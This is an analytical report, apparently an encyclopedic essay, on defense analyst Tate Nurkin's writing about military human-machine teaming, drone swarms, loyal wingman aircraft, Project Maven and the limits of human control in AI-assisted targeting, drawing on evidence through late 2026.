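# Tate Nurkin's views on autonomous weapons and human-machine teaming

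## Who Tate Nurkin is and what human-machine teaming means

Tate Nurkin is a defense analyst who writes about how drones and artificial intelligence change what armed forces can do. Much of his work concerns human-machine teaming, in which people and AI or autonomous systems work together on a shared military task. A fighter pilot who directs several pilotless aircraft is part of such a team. Nurkin also applies the term to an intelligence analyst whose software picks out vehicles in drone footage.

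Nurkin's fullest treatment of the subject is *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (2023), written with Julia Siegel of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Nurkin and Siegel argue that modern militaries must adopt teaming or risk losing ground to rivals who use AI well. They also want human judgment to stay at the center of the team. These aims can conflict, since much of the promised advantage comes from speed and human judgment takes time.

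### Career and writings

Nurkin spent twelve years at Janes, a defense intelligence company, where he managed the consulting practice and, from 2013, ran a center for strategic assessments and futures studies. In March 2018 he founded OTH Intelligence Group, which designs war games and scenario exercises for governments, companies and non-governmental organizations.

His August 2023 biography also lists fellowships at the Atlantic Council and the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), another Washington think tank, and a partnership in the advisory firm One Defense. His profile pages at both think tanks are old. The Atlantic Council's *Tate Nurkin* describes a 2019 paper as forthcoming, and CSBA's *Tate Nurkin* presents 2020 reports as recent, so August 2023 is the latest firm date for any of these posts.

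His main writings and talks on autonomy are these:

- **May 2018:** *China's Advanced Weapons Systems*, a Janes report for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Nurkin was the lead author of several.
- **March 2019:** a podcast on China's uncrewed systems for the Center for Strategic and International Studies.
- **December 2019:** Nurkin and Rodriguez (2019), *A Candle in the Dark*, a proposed US national security strategy for AI, written with Stephen Rodriguez.
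- **November 2020:** Nurkin (2020), *The Five Revolutions*, on military innovation in the Indo-Pacific, written alone.
- **December 2020:** *The importance of advancing loyal wingman technology* (2020), an op-ed in Defense News, written alone.
- **September, probably 2021:** a talk on AI and military drones to the International Team for the Study of Security Verona. In an extract that the Atlantic Council published, Nurkin observed that militaries were starting to deploy autonomous capability, and called lethal autonomous systems and swarms "ethically controversial".
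- **February 2023:** a panel in Abu Dhabi, which Nurkin moderated, with the admiral whose fleet ran Task Force 59, the US Navy's test unit for drones and AI.
- **August 2023:** the report with Siegel, which the Atlantic Council also put online as *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023).

The last date matters for interpreting Nurkin's views because the newest language model he and Siegel considered was GPT-4, which was then five months old.

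### Uncrewed, automated, autonomous

An uncrewed system is an aircraft, boat or vehicle with nobody aboard, though a person may be steering it by remote control, even from another continent. An automated system follows steps that its makers fixed in advance, the way a simple autopilot holds a heading. An autonomous system chooses among possible actions based on what it senses, within limits that people have set.

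In practice the line between automated and autonomous is blurry, and autonomy usually describes a function more than a whole machine. A drone may navigate by itself but still need a person to release its weapon. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, an article for the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2025) call it a misconception to conclude that a whole system is autonomous because particular functions are.

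An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Decision-support software only sorts data or recommends a course of action, and a person decides what to do. In a later article, *Losing the Loop* (2026), Annett and Giordano place such analytic tools at the foundational level of a spectrum of increasing autonomy.

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, unlike drones that separate operators fly at the same time. Nurkin and Rodriguez write that people set the broad terms of the mission, for instance by naming the targets, and the drones then divide the work and adapt when the enemy responds. One drone may act as a decoy while another jams a radar. In 2019, swarms were still mostly limited to demonstrations. A Chinese state company had flown 119 drones together in June 2017, but no opponent had tried to stop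 the drones in either the Chinese or the American tests.

Ukraine has since used small drone swarms in combat. In *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*, the AI education company DeepLearning.AI relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Ukrainian operator sets the target and the drones coordinate which one attacks first and when. One officer's unit had used the software more than 100 times. These drones don't meet the definition of an autonomous weapon above because a person still chooses the target, but they make decisions that a drone pilot would once have made.

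Nurkin has always treated autonomous weapons as the smaller part of his subject, military AI. He and Rodriguez thought the public preoccupation with "killer robots" was reasonable but too narrow, and they listed eight categories of military AI, from training to vehicle maintenance. They also sorted the uses of AI by their effect on people. Some uses enable people by taking over tedious work. Others remove people from dirty or dangerous jobs, such as dealing with roadside bombs. The last group, which includes drone swarms, exceeds people by working at a speed or scale that no human staff could match.

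### The four elements of a team

The 2023 definition has four elements, which Nurkin and Siegel call equally important. The table applies each element to two examples from their report. This breakdown is an interpretation, because Nurkin and Siegel do not go through the examples element by element.

| Element | Meaning in the 2023 definition | Pilot and wingman drones | Analyst and Project Maven |
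| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | Provides inputs, tests the machine, uses its outputs | The pilot | The imagery analyst |
| Machine | Anything from an algorithm to a drone swarm, with "a degree of agency to make determinations" | A handful of fairly cheap autonomous aircraft | Image-recognition software |
| Interaction | How human and machine work together on a shared mission | The pilot assigns tasks; the aircraft fly ahead to scout, jam, strike or draw fire | The software marks objects; the analyst decides which deserve attention |
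| Interface | The mechanisms and displays that connect them | Cockpit controls and displays | The analyst's screen |

Most people picture a pilot with wingman drones when they hear the term "human-machine teaming". Nurkin's op-ed for Defense News describes the pilots in such teams as "high-impact mission managers", and lists better interfaces and more trust between people and their AI partners among the unsolved technical problems. Interfaces and trust are easy to leave out of a definition based only on the aircraft, which is a good reason to include four elements rather than two.

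Project Maven is a Pentagon program that uses computer vision, software trained to recognize things in pictures, to find and tag objects or people of interest in drone video and stills. Analysts use the tags to decide where to look. Colonel Drew Cukor, a senior officer on the project, wanted analysts to get through two or three times as much work as before. Nurkin and Rodriguez quote this goal but give no measurement of whether analysts met it. They do report that the software became more accurate as it processed more data.

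They also recount the project's best-known episode, in which Google, the original contractor, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after many of its engineers objected on ethical grounds. The Pentagon carried on with another provider. The engineers were objecting to software that sorted pictures, so moral worry about military AI extends to systems that don't fire weapons.

Whether the Pentagon counts people and software as a team matters partly because, in Nurkin and Siegel's view, the "overwhelming majority" of human dealings with AI agents involve algorithms without a physical form. They offer no count, but the claim is plausible, given how many people in a large military handle data and how few fly with drones. If officials think of teaming as people plus robots, they will overlook uses in threat detection, logistics, training and office administration. They may also fail to train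 the people who work with this software, and an analyst who cannot tell when software is wrong is as much of a problem as a pilot who cannot manage a drone.

In 2019 Nurkin and Rodriguez classified the pairing of crewed and uncrewed vehicles under autonomous platforms and Maven under intelligence processing, although they already spoke of human-machine teaming in intelligence work. The 2023 definition of human-machine teaming includes both.

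The wide definition's only real limit is that the machine must have some agency, which excludes a spreadsheet but includes many other systems. A more serious problem is that the four elements don't specify how much of the deciding belongs to the human. The definition covers both a pilot who approves every shot and one whose drones choose their own targets after launch, so calling an arrangement a "team" doesn't establish that a human controls it. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), a policy brief from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, is more explicit on this point. It describes agency, the ability to make choices and act, as distributed between people and machines along a spectrum, with the balance depending on the practice.

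### The Five Revolutions

Three years before the report with Siegel, Nurkin had developed a broader scheme for sorting military technology. He began it at Janes in 2016 with four categories and later added a fifth for cyber and information operations. He complained that analysts learn very little from lists of promising technologies. Every large military in the Indo-Pacific wants AI, uncrewed systems and directed energy, and each of those has many possible uses. Nurkin found the same militaries "remarkably consistent" in the results they wanted, so he sorted by result. Siegel recounts in *Foreseeing the future of warfare* (2021) that Nurkin argued at the launch event for studying the outputs of military innovation over its inputs.

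The five "revolutions" are the large improvements that militaries hope to make in these areas:

1. Perception, processing and cognition: gathering more information and making sense of it sooner.
2. Human and machine performance: people and equipment that are stronger, better protected or better connected, through anything from exoskeletons to virtual training.
3. Manufacturing, supply chains and logistics: 3D printing, digital design, and software that predicts breakdowns.
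4. Communication, navigation, targeting and strike: hypersonic missiles and loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find something to hit), among others.
5. Cyber and information operations, including deepfakes.

Nurkin lists human-machine teaming under human and machine performance, though he concedes it could equally fit under perception, and possibly under strike. He lists drone swarms under strike.

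Nurkin ties two of the categories to the OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) loop, a model of combat decisions by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. A combatant sees something, works out what it means, chooses a response and carries it out, then starts again. The usual lesson is that the side that completes the loop faster gains an advantage. In Nurkin's scheme, the perception revolution speeds up observing, orienting and deciding, while the strike revolution is about acting.

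In 2019 Nurkin and Rodriguez wrote that AI was most relevant to the first two steps, observing and orienting. The 2020 version also includes deciding, but AI helps with that step indirectly, by giving the decision-maker better and quicker information to decide from, and does not make the decision itself.

Swarms fit the scheme badly. Classing them under strike suggests that they belong to the "act" step, after people have done the thinking. But Nurkin and Rodriguez describe a swarm as noticing the enemy's countermeasures and adjusting to them, which means it runs a small decision loop of its own. Nurkin admits that the seams between his categories "are not always clean". That flaw is tolerable in a survey of what governments are buying, but someone who wants to know which decisions a machine is making will need a different scheme.

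### Methods and funding

From November 2022 to June 2023, Nurkin and Siegel held workshops and interviews with defense and national security experts for the 2023 report. They name about twenty of the people they consulted, including military officers, academics, and scientists at service laboratories. Seven held Atlantic Council fellowships. One was a president at Janes, Nurkin's former employer, and another was a director at Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer. All took part in a personal capacity.

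The report is based on three use cases, which Nurkin and Siegel chose because they reflect the value of teaming. Such cases are a sensible way to explain an idea, but they don't show how often teams fail or how teams compare with the alternatives.

Lockheed Martin also sponsored the report. Thales, a French defense and electronics company, supported *The Five Revolutions*. The head of Thales's North American business, who sat on the Atlantic Council's board of directors, helped open the launch event. When both reports came out, Nurkin was a partner at One Defense, which advises non-traditional suppliers that want to enter the defense market.

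Both reports include the Atlantic Council's policy on intellectual independence. Under this policy, the authors are "solely responsible" for the analysis and recommendations, and neither the Council nor its donors determine the conclusions or necessarily endorse them.

The 2023 report urges the Pentagon to buy software and lower-cost uncrewed systems faster, from both established suppliers and commercial firms. That advice would be good for business at Lockheed Martin and the kind of company One Defense advises, though there is no evidence that a sponsor changed any of the report's wording.

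## The military advantage Nurkin expects, and its costs

Nurkin and Siegel's main combat example is a fight over an anti-access/area-denial (A2/AD) zone, a region where one side has so many sensors and long-range weapons that its opponent can hardly enter. They have China in mind, and write that in the worst case, American and allied forces in the Indo-Pacific could not operate effectively there. They propose sending cheap machines in first and keeping people further back.

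### Breaking into a defended zone

The cheap machines are either attritable or expendable. Attritable aircraft are reusable but cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them. Expendable aircraft, such as loitering munitions, cost even less and usually fly only once.

Nurkin described the fighter pilot's version of the idea, a team of loyal wingman drones under one pilot, in Defense News in December 2020. Together, the 2020 article and the 2023 report suggest roughly this sequence:

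1. The uncrewed aircraft fly into the zone while the crewed ones stay back. Each drone carries equipment for one job, such as a sensor, a jammer or a weapon.
2. The defenders turn on their radars and shoot, which gives away the position of the radars and launchers.
3. So many drones arrive that the defenders cannot deal with them all. Every missile they fire at a drone is one fewer for the fighters behind it.
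4. The surviving drones send back what they have found, and software filters the data so that people can pick out the targets that matter.
5. Crewed aircraft attack from longer range, against defenses that are now exposed and short of missiles.

Nurkin and Siegel list these effects in no particular order, but each makes the next easier. They also want drones to carry supplies to troops inside the zone, and note that the cargo may be harder to give up than the drone.

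The plan depends on defenders firing their missiles at the decoys. Defenders who can tell a decoy from a fighter, or who can stop drones with guns or jamming, will save their missiles. The pilot must also stay in contact with the drones where the enemy has good reason to jam radio links. In 2020, Nurkin counted secure communications among the unsolved problems. He and Siegel claim only that teaming would help forces manage the risks of operating in such a zone.

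Nurkin also made a budget argument in his 2020 article. A commission on US defense strategy had concluded in 2018 that the strategy required spending to grow by 3 to 5 percent a year after inflation. Nurkin thought that growth unlikely even before the pandemic. He saw wingmen as a cheaper way to add combat power, because a small number of advanced fighters could cover more airspace with them. He based this on a report by the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank.

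### What the losses would cost

Nurkin and Siegel put the usual price of an attritable aircraft at $2 million to $20 million, so losing 50 of them would cost $100 million to $1 billion. Those figures may be too low, since they found no agreement on whether the price includes sensors, jammers and other mission equipment.

Whether such losses are worth it depends on what the enemy gives up in return. If a defender destroys a $20 million drone with a $2 million missile, the attacker loses more money but may still benefit if the defender runs out of missiles before the fighters arrive. Nurkin and Siegel call for "new calculations of value" but do not attempt any.

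An air force that plans to lose aircraft must be able to replace them about as fast as it expects to lose them, or it can use the tactic only once. The problem is worse for crewed fighters. According to *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an Air Force taking heavy losses against China would probably wait far longer than two to three years for extra planes. Drones should be easier to build because they need no life support, cockpit displays or escape systems, but this helps only if the factories exist before the war.

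This plan reduces the danger to people but does not eliminate it. Pilots still fly, but further from the defenses. Nurkin and Siegel also expect that an enemy facing a drone swarm may start to target the people who control it from far behind the fighting.

### Watching the sea with Task Force 59

By 2023, the case for using drones and AI in surveillance had more practical experience behind it. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, covers nearly 4 million square miles and has too few ships and aircraft to watch all of it. Its naval arm, the 5th Fleet, set up Task Force 59 in September 2021 to see whether drones and AI could fill the gaps.

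Small uncrewed boats and some uncrewed aircraft add to the fleet's surveillance. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, the fleet's commander, told Nurkin's panel in Abu Dhabi that each boat could extend the surveillance network by 30 kilometers. Ten boats in a line could add up to 300 kilometers if their coverage didn't overlap. Software learns what normal traffic looks like from millions of data points these drones collect. When something unusual happens, such as a tanker stopping where tankers never stop, the software flags it and a person investigates. The fleet can then send a crewed ship where it has a reason to look.

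Nurkin and Siegel hope that this will eventually let commanders anticipate threats. But they don't report how many of the software's alarms were false, and the saving in labor depends on that number. If the software flagged hundreds of harmless fishing boats a day, the watchkeepers would have more work than before. The 30-kilometer figure also comes from the admiral in charge of the experiment. The boats were patrolling in something close to peacetime, so their record is weak evidence of how drones would fare in an A2/AD zone.

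Other commands quickly copied the idea. In October 2022, Central Command's air forces set up a task force to watch the sky, and in November its land forces set up one to stop small drones. In April 2023, the Navy extended the experiments to its 4th Fleet, which operates in Latin American waters and put the work under its existing staff. Nurkin and Siegel thought the hard part was expanding from such units to the whole military.

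### The argument from China

Both of Nurkin's later reports treat delay as a danger in itself. The 2023 report gives China as its example of a rival that could benefit from delay. *Eye to Eye in AI* (Konaev and Nurkin, 2022), a study of how the Pentagon buys and uses AI, provides the evidence for that worry.

Konaev and Nurkin cite an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, based on a review of 343 Chinese military contracts, that China's military spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That seemed to match American spending. They worried most about China using AI for training and swarming. Chinese forces have little combat experience, and AI opponents in war games and simulated dogfights could partly make up for that. As for swarming, a Chinese state institute reportedly launched 200 loitering munitions from a light truck in 2020, and in 2021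 a Chinese company released a video of six uncrewed boats driving a crewed vessel out of Chinese waters. Konaev and Nurkin thought such boats would be especially useful in a confrontation short of war, when the other side hesitates to shoot.

These examples are better evidence of China's intentions than of its abilities. A contract shows what an army wants to buy, and several of the demonstrations come from state media or a company's own video. Konaev and Nurkin reject the fatalism of Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's first chief software officer, who resigned in 2021 and declared that China had effectively won. They conclude only that the stakes are high and time is short.

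Konaev and Nurkin also warn that it would be counterproductive to rush out systems that fail in the field merely to "one-up" China. In a 2021 Pentagon test, targeting software was right about 25 percent of the time when it had to interpret data from different angles, but it estimated its accuracy at 90 percent. A commander who believed that estimate would be worse off than one with no software. So the China argument supports faster adoption only of systems that work, and it takes time to test which ones do.

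### The frozen middle and the valley of death

Nurkin and Siegel believe AI has developed faster than the Pentagon can absorb it. They blame a "frozen middle" of fairly senior officers and civilians whose habits and incentives favor caution. Each new purchase passes through several layers of review.

Rivalry between the services adds to the delay. In their best example, the Army wanted an algorithm that the Navy had developed for electronic warfare, the contest over radio and radar signals. The transfer required an agreement between two laboratories. The Navy's lab took nine months to approve the agreement, and after eighteen months officials decided that it was inadequate anyway, so the Army still didn't have the algorithm. David Tremper, the Pentagon's director for electronic warfare, said that one service had "lawyered up against the other". This is a single anecdote, but the government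 already had the software, so neither technology nor money explains the failure.

Konaev and Nurkin describe a later obstacle, which the defense industry calls the "valley of death". A start-up can now get Pentagon money for research and a prototype fairly easily. Money for production comes much later, because the product first needs a place in the defense budget, and the start-up's investors may not wait that long. Konaev and Nurkin thought a full remedy would require action by Congress and possibly years of work.

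In the meantime, Nurkin and Siegel want the Pentagon to help start-ups work with large contractors. Most military AI will go into existing aircraft, ships and networks, and large contractors control the upgrades. Start-ups told Nurkin and Siegel that these contractors were unwilling to engage. The contractors thought that start-ups didn't understand military purchasing and built things that were hard to fit into a larger system. Officials hesitated to bring the two together because they feared breaking procurement rules. Nurkin and Siegel want officials to find out how much the rules allow. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, made a similar point in their report, saying that sometimes the authority exists and nobody has tried to use it.

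The Pentagon's testing procedures suit ships and tanks, for which testing largely ends when production begins. AI software keeps changing after delivery, so Konaev and Nurkin want testing to continue for as long as the software is in use. This is hard to reconcile with their call for speed, because continued testing adds work and requires computing power and specialists that the Pentagon lacked.

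Accrete AI, a company with a federal technology business, sponsored the 2022 report, and its federal technology chief reviewed drafts. Such firms would benefit from easier access for smaller suppliers, but the report's diagnosis doesn't depend on its sponsor, because Pentagon officials were making much the same complaints.

### Wingman aircraft since 2025

The US Air Force calls its loyal wingmen Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Prototypes from General Atomics and Anduril first flew in August and October 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025). Like Nurkin, the service justifies them by saying they could help overwhelm the air defenses in an A2/AD zone.

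On June 17, 2026, the Air Force gave both companies production contracts for at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, and it eventually wants about 1,000, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. By the end of July, the first aircraft had left Anduril's Ohio production line, Ryan reported in *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (2026).

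This is real progress, and the contracts came four months ahead of schedule. Anduril, a newer company, won a place in a contest that also included Boeing, Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin, which suggests that the valley of death can be crossed. It still took a long time. Nurkin's 2020 article mentioned a test flight that April of the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an earlier wingman drone, and the first production order came about six years later.

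The Air Force has ordered the drones before making its final choice of the software that will fly them and respond to the pilot. Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are competing to supply that software, and the Air Force plans to decide in summer 2027. One General Atomics prototype crashed shortly after takeoff in April 2026. Its test flights stopped for about six weeks, then resumed with a software fix.

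The price has moved toward the top of Nurkin and Siegel's range, and perhaps beyond it. The exact figure is secret, but Air & Space Forces Magazine gives a target of under roughly $30 million, a third of the price of an F-35. At $30 million each, losing 50 would cost $1.5 billion, as much as 16 or 17 F-35s, and would remove a third of the first 150.

Storing, transporting and maintaining hundreds of jets also costs money, on top of the purchase price. Sharp (2025), in *CCA Sticker Shock*, criticized the Air Force and outside analysts for discussing these aircraft almost entirely in terms of price per airframe. The Congressional Research Service listed storage and upkeep among the open questions for Congress, though it noted that training crews in simulators could reduce wear on the aircraft.

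A change in design matters even more for the A2/AD case. According to Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031*, the Air Force has moved away from its earlier attritable designs because purely expendable aircraft seemed unlikely to survive modern air defenses. The new aircraft are larger than the Valkyrie, and planners want them to be harder to detect. A commander will be slower to use such an aircraft as bait. Nurkin and Siegel's plan can still work because it also includes expendable drones, but those drones will probably have to do the cheapest and riskiest jobs.

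No one has yet used the American drone wingmen in a war, so the best support for their value against China comes from tabletop exercises. Forecast International's *U.S. CCAs* (2025) reports that the Mitchell Institute found the wingmen could be instrumental in winning control of the air against defenses in the South China Sea. An exercise can show that a plan is coherent, but its result depends on what the designers assume about the drones and the defenders.

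In 2020 Nurkin judged that China's swarm technology had matured faster than its wingman drones. By December 2024 Peter Layton of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, thought Chinese manufacturers could catch up with the United States in wingman drones, according to RUSI's *China’s ‘loyal wingman’ drones open new front in military competition with US* (2024).

### Drones and swarms in Ukraine

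The war in Ukraine provides the combat evidence that Nurkin's argument lacked in 2020. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, reports that drones cause about 80 percent of battlefield casualties and 60 to 70 percent of Russian equipment losses. Nurkin was plainly right when he predicted in 2021, as quoted by the Atlantic Council, that uncrewed systems were "nearly certain to become even more pervasive".

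The war also supports the warning about replacement. By Molloy's figures, Ukraine used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025. More than 500 companies were building them. Most are small and cost a tiny fraction of the price of a jet, so the numbers don't apply directly to wingmen. But they show how much industry a country needs before it can treat aircraft as expendable.

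Some Ukrainian tactics closely resemble the A2/AD plan. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), small strike drones wear down the defenses around an important target, and artillery then destroys the target. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* describes how Ukraine has launched small drones from uncrewed boats and destroyed costly air defenses.

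Evidence suggests that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones were less efficient than smaller ones, which RUSI connects to a lack of planning software. Better guidance, however, has made a large difference. CSIS reports that drones with autonomous navigation hit their targets about 70 to 80 percent of the time, up from 10 to 20 percent, so Ukrainian forces often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This supports Nurkin's view that AI multiplies the value of cheap machines. The main doubt is whether this advantage would hold over longer distances. Most drone engagements in Ukraine take place within 10 kilometers, and a drone would have to be much bigger and more expensive to cross a stretch of the Pacific.

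True swarms have played only a small part in the war in Ukraine. CSIS found in 2025 that swarming was still limited to small experiments. RUSI concluded in 2026 that Ukraine had not used swarms on any meaningful scale, and described the current technology as one operator controlling many drones. That is still a large advance, since a 2007 study predicted that one person could reliably control no more than five vehicles, and one person can now control as many as 100. Ukraine also uses small groups of drones that coordinate which one attacks first. These are closer to a real swarm, but they are a minor part of a war that uses up hundreds of thousands of drones a month.

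The word "swarm" causes confusion. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) criticizes the routine use of the word for Russia's mass attacks with Shahed drones. RUSI calls Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 strike on Russian bombers with 117 partly autonomous drones, only "swarm-like".

With one system in use at the front in November 2026, an operator marks an area on a map, and software plans routes for a group of cargo drones so that they don't collide. The drones fly there without satellite navigation, and the operator takes manual control of each for the last few minutes. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) credits the system with helping one battalion double its deliveries within a month. The software has taken over the routine flying, the kind of gain Nurkin and Siegel expected, but the drones don't work out a plan together.

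Individual drones are gaining independence faster than groups of drones are. On December 2, 2026, Russia struck Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Such a drone is an autonomous weapon even if it flies alone.

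## Where human judgment enters

A drone that finds and strikes its own target has no human teammate at the moment of the attack. For American teams, Nurkin and Siegel instead recommend "keeping humans—and human judgment—at the center", arguing that machines are good at processing data while people bring judgment and social intelligence. But they never define "the center", and their definition of a team also leaves open how much the human decides. They also want the Pentagon to stress "the centrality of human agency" when it promotes teaming to Congress and the public, so it is worth checking whether the phrase describes how people and software actually make decisions.

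### From detection to strike

Much of the AI in a targeting team does what Nurkin and Siegel call sense-making, combining and interpreting data so that people can understand what is happening and decide what to do. Their example is Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon effort to connect sensors and weapons across the services. Software would pool the sensor data, identify targets and recommend a weapon for each. This was still mostly a concept in 2023, but Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall had announced in September 2021 that his service had used target-recognition algorithms in a live kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result.

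Suppose the target is a missile launcher at the edge of a town. The table divides the work roughly as Nurkin and Siegel describe, but the failures are this report's own examples.

| Step | What the software does | What the person does | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | Marks a possible launcher in drone video | Decides whether to look closer | The software marks a fuel truck, or the analyst ignores everything it leaves unmarked |
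| Identify | Matches the object with other sensors and stored records | Confirms that it is a military target and checks who is nearby | The records are out of date, and the analyst assumes that someone has checked them |
| Choose | Ranks the target and recommends a weapon | Decides whether the strike is lawful and worthwhile | The ranking leaves out the clinic next door, and the commander takes the top item on the list |
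| Strike | Passes coordinates to the weapon | Gives the order, and can still cancel it | The launcher drives off, or a family arrives, after the last look |
| Check | Compares images from before and after | Judges the result and looks for civilian harm | The images don't show who was inside, and nobody investigates |

A person decides something in every row, but by the third row the commander is relying on earlier work and may have no way to see its flaws. For example, a commander may choose carefully from a list of ten targets that software helped to write.

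A correct detection can still lead to a mistaken attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a case from the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Project Maven's image-recognition software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was about who was in it.

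### Five open questions about agency

Nurkin and Siegel use "agency" for the problem of which member of a team makes which decision. They ask five questions about it, which in plainer words are:

1. Which part of the team makes decisions, and in what circumstances?
2. When might the machine's judgment override the commander's?
3. How will the answers affect whom the military recruits, retrains and keeps?
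4. How can the United States avoid or limit small battlefield mistakes that have large strategic consequences?
5. How does the risk of AI-enabled decisions in kill chains compare with the human error that already happens there?

They don't answer any of these questions. They say that existing laws, policies and ethical principles provide a useful foundation for answers, and that the Pentagon will have to keep revisiting its rules as the technology changes. That is reasonable for a short report, but it leaves the central recommendation unfinished, because without answers to at least the first two questions, nobody can tell whether a particular team keeps human judgment at its center.

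The question about overriding a commander is the hardest to reconcile with a human-centered team. The answer depends largely on whether the software blocks a strike or starts one. Software that blocks a strike after detecting a school would protect civilians from a hasty commander, though a false alarm could leave troops without support. Software that fires after the commander has refused would end human control. A military could sensibly allow machines to block strikes but not start them. It would still need a rule for emergencies such as a missile closing on a ship, when the commander has no time to decide and must give permission in advance.

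Recruitment affects the quality of human judgment. Junior analysts learn to recognize a launcher by looking at a lot of footage. If software takes over that work, the military may have fewer senior analysts who can tell when the software is wrong.

Human control is also a weak safeguard when a machine's controllers disagree. An infantry captain might want a shared drone to watch a road while an artillery officer wants it over a hill. Nurkin and Siegel say that teams with several people need protocols for who is in control, whose priorities come first and what happens when instructions conflict.

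### Trust and training

Nurkin and Siegel want people to have an appropriate level of trust in machines rather than as much trust as possible. An analyst who believes bad software may help kill the wrong people, but analysts also waste good software when they ignore it.

Part of the work is making the machines trustworthy through careful design and rigorous testing. The training data must also be secure, because nobody can rely on an algorithm if an enemy may have tampered with that data. Nurkin and Siegel also want people to be able to see how a machine perceives its surroundings and reaches a conclusion. They think opaque software can still be useful, but that people will adopt it more slowly.

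The most practical proposal is to have operators "try to break the technology" in realistic conditions. An analyst might give image software pictures taken in fog, or show it a decoy, to learn where it fails. The analyst would learn more from this than from an average accuracy score or the software's own estimate of its reliability. That estimate can be far too high, as it was in the 2021 Pentagon test of targeting software.

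Nurkin and Siegel insist that people need just as much preparation as their machines. They warn that an untrained person may fail to notice when a language model is hallucinating (making up false information), or may interfere needlessly with a machine that is working well. Telling people to be more skeptical would reduce the first mistake but encourage the second, so training has to teach them when to step in.

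Their evidence on hallucination comes from the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting, where officers used language models in planning exercises. The planners refined their options using background from the models, such as information on economic ties within a region. The organizers concluded that "falsification is still a human responsibility". They feared that an untrained user would accept whatever output confirmed an existing belief.

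In 2023 Nurkin and Siegel understood the worry that relying heavily on language models could be premature or even counterproductive, and they recommended experiments. Less than three years later, American forces were using one in the 2026 campaign in Iran. Anthropic's model Claude provided "an additional reasoning layer" within Maven, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan.

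### Comparing machine error with human error

The fifth question is partly fair, because critics of military AI sometimes compare it with a careful human decision when the real alternative is often a decision by someone tired or misinformed. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. In August 2021 an American strike in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after US forces misidentified them. If software could prevent some of these mistakes, refusing to use it would also lead to deaths.

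Nurkin and Siegel raise the comparison but do not work it out. Suppose human staff make 1,000 targeting decisions and get 4 percent wrong, which is 40 mistakes. With AI, the same staff make 5,000 decisions and get 2 percent wrong, which is 100 mistakes. The error rate has halved, but there are two and a half times as many mistakes. At a 2 percent error rate, the total stays at 40 or fewer only if the staff make no more than 2,000 decisions.

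Although the numbers are invented, the problem is real, because militaries buy this software partly to strike more targets in less time. Faster strikes may shorten a war and so save lives overall, as a defender of AI could argue, but that doesn't follow from a low error rate per target. Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do, since one missile that hits a full school does more harm than dozens that hit empty sheds.

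The available figures are inconclusive. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since, and these figures measure object recognition, not how often a strike goes wrong.

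Strike records are more relevant but harder to get. Shabibi looked at Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. But the military keeps secret how many strikes used Maven's algorithms, so outsiders cannot separate the software's effect from that of other changes in the campaign.

Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that the choice between human and machine matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards" (O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). This bears on the fifth question, because a military that doesn't investigate its strikes can't compare the error rates of people and machines.

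### When approval becomes a habit

The main objection to Nurkin and Siegel's position is that a person can remain formally in charge and still decide very little. Software selects what the person sees, and it works so fast that the person has little time to look for anything else. After a few hundred sound recommendations, the person starts approving them out of habit.

Psychologists call this automation bias, which GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* defines as a tendency to trust "a fast, confident system more than a slow, skeptical human". In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants without the aid did better on a monitoring task. Those with it missed events that the computer did not flag, and sometimes followed its advice when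 their training and accurate instruments contradicted it.

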